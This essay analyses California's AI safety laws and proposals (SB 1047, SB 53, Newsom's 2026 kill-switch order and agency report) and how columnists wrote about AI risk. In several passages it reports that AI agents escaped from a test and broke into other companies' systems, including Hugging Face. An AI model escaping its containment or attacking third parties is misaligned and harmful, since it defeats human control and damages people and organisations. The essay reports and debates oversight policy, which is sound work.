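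| Size of the catastrophe | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish it | The same |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No; the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
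| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours, including some that harm nobody | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; mostly incidents that cause injury or death |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on these risks |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the training run's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
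| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Yes | No |
| CalCompute | A plan, if the legislature funds it | The same |

SB 53 left out most of the verification in the advisers' "trust but verify" formula. It requires a company to publish a safety plan and allows fines for breaking it, which goes further than the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024. But no outsider has to check whether the plan is any good or whether the company follows it. For a model just above SB 1047's threshold, the largest fine is a tenth of what that bill would have allowed for a first violation.

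Newsom's warning about false security fits SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risk, better than it fits the bill he vetoed. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, the clearest warning sign since SB 53 passed. California Political Review's *AI Kill-Switch Folly* (2026) cites officials who said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

### Back to audits and a shutdown

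On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both bills, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Their support probably committed them to little, because, as CalMatters pointed out, neither law requires a company to use an auditor.

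Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order to speed up the laws' implementation. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the state still has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations and until 1 December 2027 to finish the main work on the register. SB 1047 would have required annual audits starting in January 2026.

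The order also asked two state agencies and a group of experts for proposals by 16 November. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the four ideas they had to consider:

- auditors who work inside the laboratories of frontier companies;
- outside checks on the safety plans and reports that companies already have to file;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an outside body would test regularly;
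- a wider definition of the incidents companies must report, to include a loss of control over a model.

SB 1047 had contained versions of all four. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* linked the order to the vetoed shutdown requirement, and Wiener said he was glad the framework he had laid out in 2024 was still guiding policy. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose comments to Al Jazeera appear in UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*, thought the old bill was more specific than the order. The bill required safeguards before training began, whereas the order was about stopping a model that had already gone wrong.

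The order did not require AI companies to do anything. Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, one of the groups that had campaigned for the veto, said it "doesn't really do very much". In KALW's *Some AI experts argue Newsom executive order falls short on oversight* (2026), he described it as an attempt to be seen acting on the issue of the moment. Newsom admitted that a kill switch "means a lot of things depending on who you talk to", and said he wanted the experts to define the term.

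### What the agencies proposed

The agencies met the deadline. Their 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. Its four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who had reviewed the draft of the 2025 report, and Rob Reich of Stanford, who had advised the federal institute whose work Newsom praised in his veto message.

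The recommendations went further than SB 1047, which would have required each company to write its own safety plan and hire its own auditor. The governor's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes that the state set minimum standards and that independent bodies test models throughout training, development and use. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license the auditors and might also decide which auditor examines which company. That could matter because, as Rif Saurous of the testing organization METR had told a state Senate hearing, auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with laboratories that might hire them again.

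Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, a day less than under SB 1047. Whistleblower protection would cover former employees as well as contractors, whom SB 1047 would also have covered. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, which SB 1047 did not fund.

The most striking change is that the new proposal would let state officials order a company to shut down a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. SB 1047 only required developers to be able to turn their models off. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarizes a report by the Anadolu news agency, the order would take effect at once, and the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove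 the threat, lift the order when the danger had passed, and investigate what had happened. In 2024 the R Street Institute attacked SB 1047 for giving a state body control of the kill switch. The bill did not do that, but Newsom's agencies have now proposed something close to it.

They also addressed the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, which SB 1047 did not cover separately. Companies would have to disclose how much computing they devote to this work, and the state could cap the amount if it created a material risk of catastrophe. The agencies advised against an immediate cap. *Newsom*, a campaign page from AI Special Session, quotes that advice and rejects it, arguing that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late. Governor Newsom had accepted much the same reasoning about catastrophes in his veto message.

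Neither Newsom's summary nor the recommendations that CalMatters lists include a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, a large part of SB 1047 and the one companies fought hardest in 2024. The courts may deal with some of the question of companies' duty first. In the week the report came out, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, without the powers that SB 1047 would have given him.

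The most charitable reading of Newsom's change of mind is that he asked for evidence in 2024, got it in 2026 and acted on it. That is consistent with his veto message, and no one can be sure that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-ins. But even if it had not, it would already have given the state outside audits and reports of incidents that harmed nobody, which is the kind of evidence he said was missing. Because of the veto, California learned about the problem largely from what the companies and their victims chose to disclose.

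### The argument in autumn 2026

Opinion writers that autumn wrote mostly about the new plan, and reporters did more than columnists to remind readers of the veto. CalMatters put the rejected bill in the headline of its news story on the September order and described Newsom's position as a "change of tune". Axios mentioned his likely 2028 presidential run in its article on the order and noted that his position on the kill switch matched what the leading laboratories were already working toward.

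CalMatters' op-ed *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (12 October 2026) welcomed the order but called for the law to cover "delegated authority" as well, meaning the decisions that a person or company lets an AI system make without asking first. A limit on what an agent may do applies from the start, while a kill switch works only after somebody has noticed a problem.

The hostile article in California Political Review, which first ran in the California Globe, called the order "a study group with better lighting". It argued that a compulsory shutdown switch would burden interstate commerce in violation of the US Constitution, and that California could not command a computing cluster in Texas or a laboratory in London. The constitutional objection is serious, but the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on pork makes it much less certain than the article suggests. The article's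 practical objection is stronger. Once people have copied and modified a model, shutting off the developer's version becomes "whack-a-mole". The final text of SB 1047 allowed for this by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled, and a shutdown order from the state would face the same difficulty.

Reactions from people who work on AI policy were warmer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the recommendations "sharp and tightly focused", in Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The governor's office had collected these reactions, so they were likely to be favourable. Cuéllar, who had helped lead the 2025 advisers and was by then Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation.

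The recommendations have no force until the legislature passes them. Newsom said in late November that he would call a special session if legislative leaders agreed. In KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026), he estimated that waiting for the next administration would mean a delay of five or six months. By 2 December he had not called the session. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that he planned another executive order instead, so that state agencies could prepare for laws that had not yet passed. Four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations.

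Newsom had little time left. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, said in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the new members would meet for about two hours on 7 December and then go home until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law", but he will need new bills to do it because all those still pending from the last session expired on 30 November.

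## Did the debate change how columnists write about AI risk?

There is little evidence that the fight over SB 1047 changed how newspaper columnists write about AI risk. Some of them did change their wording between 2023 and 2026, but they cited warnings from people in the industry, better models and, in 2026, AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. The phrase "kill switch", which opponents used against the bill in 2024, did survive in politics, and Newsom asked his advisers to study one in September 2026.

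### Five articles, counted

The table compares the articles by Li and Bengio in Fortune, Ng's in TIME, and Lin's and the editorial in the Los Angeles Times. The word counts cover the body of each article and leave out headlines, captions, links to other stories and the bill's name. "Liability" includes "liable" and "catastrophe" includes "catastrophic", but "safety" does not include "safe".

| Word | Li (against) | Bengio (for) | Ng (against) | Lin (for) | Editorial (for) |
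|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Critical harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Hypothetical | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Liability | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Safety | 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Innovation | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Open source | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill switch | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the five articles mentions extinction. Lin cited a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that compared AI's risks to pandemics and nuclear war, but he left out that the statement was about the risk of extinction. Li used the language of disaster only for the bill, which she said would "devastate" the open-source community, "cripple" academic research and "deal a death knell" to academic AI.

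All five articles contain the phrase "stifle innovation" or a close variant. Li and Ng said the bill would do this, while Bengio, Lin and the editorial board repeated the charge to answer it. Bengio used the word "innovation" as often as Li did. The opponents had framed this part of the debate, and supporters spent some of their limited space denying the charge.

"Liability" was also mainly an opponents' term. Li and Ng used it in their own complaint about the bill, while the editorial board used it only to report what opponents were saying. Supporters used "safety" more often than opponents did, mainly because Bengio used it eight times.

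Bengio's article also shows why a missing word is weak evidence of what a writer believes. He had signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but in August 2024 he wrote of "foreseeable risks", compared AI with medicines, aircraft and food, and mentioned neither extinction nor catastrophe. He was trying to persuade legislators and a governor, with some help from Wiener's office, and may have judged that milder words would work better.

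These counts are so small that one editor's choices could have changed them. The articles appeared within about six weeks of each other, and none was part of a regular column. The table therefore describes the vocabulary used at the height of the debate, and only a comparison over time can show whether that vocabulary lasted.

### Changes the law required, and changes writers chose

A statute has to specify a harm that a judge can recognise and measure, so anyone drafting a bill like SB 1047 would have had to replace "extinction" with something like "critical harm". But nothing required the figure to be $500 million, and the legislature chose a different one the next year in SB 53, which uses the term "catastrophic risk".

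Supporters had a second reason to drop the word, since Wiener was trying to avoid talk of the "Terminator". Some opponents, such as Lofgren and Reason, kept bringing up the idea of extinction. By the summer of 2024, critics of the bill sometimes found that idea more useful than advocates did, because it made the bill easier to mock.

Opinion writers did not adopt the replacement term, "critical harm." Lin and the Los Angeles Times board wrote of "catastrophic" harm instead. Greenhut, a regular newspaper columnist, used "critical harm" in his article on the veto, but only when quoting the business groups' letter.

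Wiener's August amendments also contributed to the shift from safety to liability, because they made SB 1047 more of a liability law. But CalChamber and Li had complained about liability before those amendments, and Ng was trying to persuade TIME's readers when he introduced SB 1047 as a liability bill. He could have mentioned its testing rules or whistleblower protections first, as a supporter probably would have.

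"Safety" was also acquiring a narrower, more bureaucratic meaning. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that the word was rare in OpenAI's publications from 2016 to 2018, and that its use rose fivefold in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI increasingly linked it to risk and governance. By mid-2025 it often appeared in phrases such as "safety check" and "safety testing". Bengio's article uses similar phrases, including "safety testing requirements" and "safety protocols". SB 1047 can hardly have started this change, because OpenAI was already writing about a "safety policy" and "safety requirement" in 2019. The bill's drafters are more likely to have borrowed the industry's language than the other way round.

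"Doomer" is a label for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces an article for MIT Technology Review, notes that many of these people would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety. The label predates SB 1047, but it suited the bill's opponents because it describes a person's temperament, which lets the speaker avoid discussing the evidence. Reason called SB 1047 "doomsday-driven" in an August 2024 headline.

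By 2026 writers were applying the label "doomer" well beyond the small group it first described. The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI* reports a growing view on the American right that "AI doomerism" is "dumb if not dastardly". Its example of a doomer is Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist who writes about politics in general. Even people who reject the label now have to address it. Dean Ball subtitled his 2026 essay *2023* "Why I am Not a Doomer".

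### The same writers before and after

A fair test is to compare what a writer said about AI risk in 2023 with what the same writer said after the veto. This is possible for two writers at the New York Times.

Klein's column "This Changes Everything" appeared in March 2023, eleven months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Klein cited a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was a 10 percent chance that humans would lose control of AI, resulting in extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He argued that people must either adapt to the technology much faster or agree to slow it down.

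He returned to the subject on 4 March 2025, five months after the veto, in the introduction to a podcast episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task, would arrive in "just a couple of years", and added, "We're not ready." He attributed his urgency to months of calls from people in AI laboratories, researchers who follow their work and former White House officials.

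In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's main adviser on AI. Klein said he found the policy conversation frustrating because people announce the most transformative technology in history and then "get a little hazy" about what to do. He objected that everything the government had done was voluntary. SB 1047, which California's legislature had passed only six months earlier, was an unusually detailed attempt to make some of it compulsory.

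By October 2026 Klein had changed his emphasis again. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian translation of a Times column, he observes that most discussion of AI concerns the danger of catastrophe, and asks what happens if the technology turns out as its investors hope. He has Americans imagine a red button that would make China far more powerful than the United States. In return they would get cheap energy, new medicines and lives of luxury, but they could never take back the control they had given up. He then replaces China with AI in the same scenario.

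Klein thinks the most likely danger is a gradual loss of control, according to Fakti's summary of his column, *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати*. Companies, governments and individuals would each hand a few more decisions to AI because it is faster. One of his examples is a Meta assistant that can read a person's email, calendar and bank accounts, and becomes more useful as people let it see more of their lives.

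His wording did change. In 2023 he wrote about both loss of control and extinction, and in 2026 he set extinction aside and wrote about loss of control. This moved him further from SB 1047. The bill dealt with sudden disasters that a court could measure in deaths or dollars, and an attorney general could not sue over a million people's separate decisions to let an AI assistant answer their email.

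Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the same newspaper, moved in a similar direction. In February 2023, after a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, he worried that such systems would learn to manipulate people into harmful acts and might one day carry out dangerous acts themselves. In March 2025, ten days after Klein's podcast, he wrote that companies would probably claim to have built AGI in 2026 or 2027, and that almost nobody was prepared. He based this on the alarm he heard from people inside the industry and the improvement he saw in the models.

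Writers outside the newspapers have been more explicit about why they changed. In *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective on 11 September 2026, the scientist and essayist Erik Hoel recalls that he wrote anxious essays about AI at first, then became more sceptical after GPT-4 because regular use convinced him that the models were bad writers and thinkers. He says he became alarmed again that summer because AI solved famous problems in mathematics and agents committed what he counts as at least 20 felonies. Ball still opposes "doomers" but finds that the rhetoric has become "shriller" and the terms of debate "starker" since 2023. He misses the days when the question was only an intellectual exercise.

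This comparison has no matching pair of columns from the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg, the Financial Times, the Los Angeles Times, CalMatters or Vox. It also has no earlier or later counterpart to Greenhut's article from the week of the veto. Two writers at one New York newspaper are a poor basis for a claim about American columnists, especially Californian ones.

### What studies of news coverage have measured

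Content analysis can cover far more writing than a comparison of individual writers. Researchers collect thousands of articles and classify their themes or tone, now often with the help of a language model. Several such studies include articles from 2024, but none compares opinion articles from before and after the veto.

The wording of the AI debate was changing well before SB 1047 existed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the language of warning became much more common in AI coverage after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. References to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" that didn't specify the risk also became more frequent.

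The closest study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), sorts Swedish newspaper op-eds by whether their main argument concerns a short-term risk, such as racial bias in facial recognition, a long-term risk, such as human extinction, or no risk at all. Most of the op-eds had no central argument about risk. After ChatGPT's release, those on short-term risk increased sharply and those on long-term risk only modestly. If American op-eds followed the same pattern, columnists were already shifting toward present harms when Lofgren and Li urged California to focus on them.

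*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined articles from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI, 7.24 percent (about 1,180) mentioned existential risks. Half mentioned risks to society such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third mentioned legal problems such as privacy and discrimination. These percentages are approximate because the language model that sorted the articles made a fair number of mistakes. The period includes the veto of SB 1047, but a single figure for nearly three years cannot show whether coverage changed.

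Even so, the low figure suggests that dramatic stories about AI, which are easy to remember, may have been a small part of what newspapers printed in 2023. That year Nicholas Diakopoulos, who co-wrote the study, complained of the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Allaham and his colleagues also found existential risks more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent), so worry about AI catastrophe was not a particularly left-wing subject before 2025, despite what some conservatives say about Klein.

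Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to extract the lesson of each of about 8,900 English-language news articles on AI. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than those from China, India and the Middle East to have a cautionary lesson. North American news was also more negative about other subjects. After Piper and Pearman accounted for the articles' tone, the gap shrank to 5 points, so about two-thirds of the apparent extra caution reflected tone. Their data end on 9 September 2024, the day SB 1047 reached Newsom.

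*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) covers the three months after the veto, but it excludes the editorials and opinion pieces that matter here. Paluch analysed 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets and found that their emotional tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, even though statements about the future became more hopeful. The release of ChatGPT made no reliable difference to how hopeful those statements were. If a product that reached 100 million users in two months had no reliable effect, the effect of a California bill would be hard to detect by this method.

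Other studies provide only limited evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025) examined 300 articles from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post and found existential risk among five recurring fears, but it covers only one year. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) found that regulation had become a more prominent topic and that both positive and negative language had increased since 2022. Its articles end in July 2024, just before the op-eds began.

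In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) use newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024, along with 57 interviews, to identify three main debates about AI. One is whether to speed up its development or slow it down. The last interviews took place in 2023, so people in the field were already arguing in those terms before SB 1047.

To answer this question properly, someone would have to collect every opinion article on AI that a fixed set of newspapers published between 2023 and 2026 and count how often the same words appear each month. If SB 1047 changed how columnists write about AI risk, the change should begin in the summer of 2024 and be larger in California's newspapers than in New York's.

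### Other explanations

The available evidence on timing points mostly to causes other than the debate, such as the 2024 election. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes a turn from safety toward innovation and competition between countries. The clearest sign was a summit in Paris in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. But the study finds an early hint of the turn at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which added innovation to the agenda. Li, Bengio and Ng had not yet published anything about SB 1047 in these magazines, so their heavy use of "innovation" may have followed an existing trend.

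Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and that this made a backlash inevitable. He thinks the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions by 2025 and 2026. Amodei has an interest in presenting his company as sensible and moderate. Still, on his account, SB 1047 may have mattered indirectly, since the bill gave people who were tired of the alarm something specific to oppose.

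The spread of the term AGI probably did more than the SB 1047 debate to shape Klein's and Roose's 2025 columns. The term shifts attention from what a model might do to when a certain kind of model will arrive, and "we're not ready" is a natural response to a predicted date. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objects that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The warning is fair, though Klein used the idea of AGI to ask why governments were doing so little.

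Opinion about AI also changes as the products do. *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse*, a column published on 2 February 2026, describes "yet another swing" in popular accounts of AI. Late in 2025, people were talking about a financial bubble and doubting the path ahead for research. Within weeks, some major models became much better at writing software, and the mood changed. If one round of updates can shift opinion this quickly, a columnist's views in any given month are weak evidence of the effect of a bill that failed more than a year earlier.

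Familiarity is a simpler explanation for the quiet period. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* suggested that people had started using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties, and had "just stopped talking about the end of the world". That is an exaggeration, given what Klein and Roose had written the year before, but the debate had cooled since 2023, and the quiet ended before 2026 was over.

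### Extinction returns

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post had drawn over 110 million views by 9 September, when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on keeping AI under human control, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

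Such estimates were not new. Researchers call them "p(doom)", the probability of doom, and Geoffrey Hinton had long put his at 10 to 20 percent. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026), a column published the next day, says that Amodei and many others had given its writers similar warnings for years. It attributes the different reaction to the "tone and timing" of Coxon's post. The timing matters more, since the extinction statement of 2023 had been just as blunt. By September 2026, readers knew that AI agents had broken out of their tests and attacked real companies.

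Axios' comparison with Boeing helps explain why the numbers now sounded so different. People in a laboratory can use a 10 percent p(doom) to express great uncertainty about something nobody has built before. A passenger who heard the same figure from an aircraft maker's head of safety would get off the plane. But Americans had already been turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centers, so fear of extinction explains only part of the public's hostility.

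Several opinion writers say the break-ins changed their minds or made them more worried. In Common Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here*, a veteran left-wing campaigner writes that he once considered AI a secondary issue and understood its dangers only "in the abstract". The break-ins made those dangers concrete for him, and he now calls the race to build more powerful AI the most urgent threat humanity faces. He lists extinction among the dangers, along with surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons.

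Loss of control has become at least as prominent a concern as extinction, and some of the people raising it lead research at AI companies. That autumn Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. He wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. In the summer of 2024, Meta's warnings to California had been about the dangers of regulation.

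Writing in The American Spectator in 2024, Greenhut dismissed the fears behind SB 1047 as science fiction. Two years later a senior editor at The American Conservative used the same comparison to make the opposite point, writing that the idea of AI agents going off-script had gone "from sci-fi-sounding speculation to established fact". His evidence was the attack on Hugging Face, which happened almost two years after Newsom vetoed the bill. These are different writers at different magazines, so this is not a change of mind, and the editor admits that many of his colleagues disagree with him.
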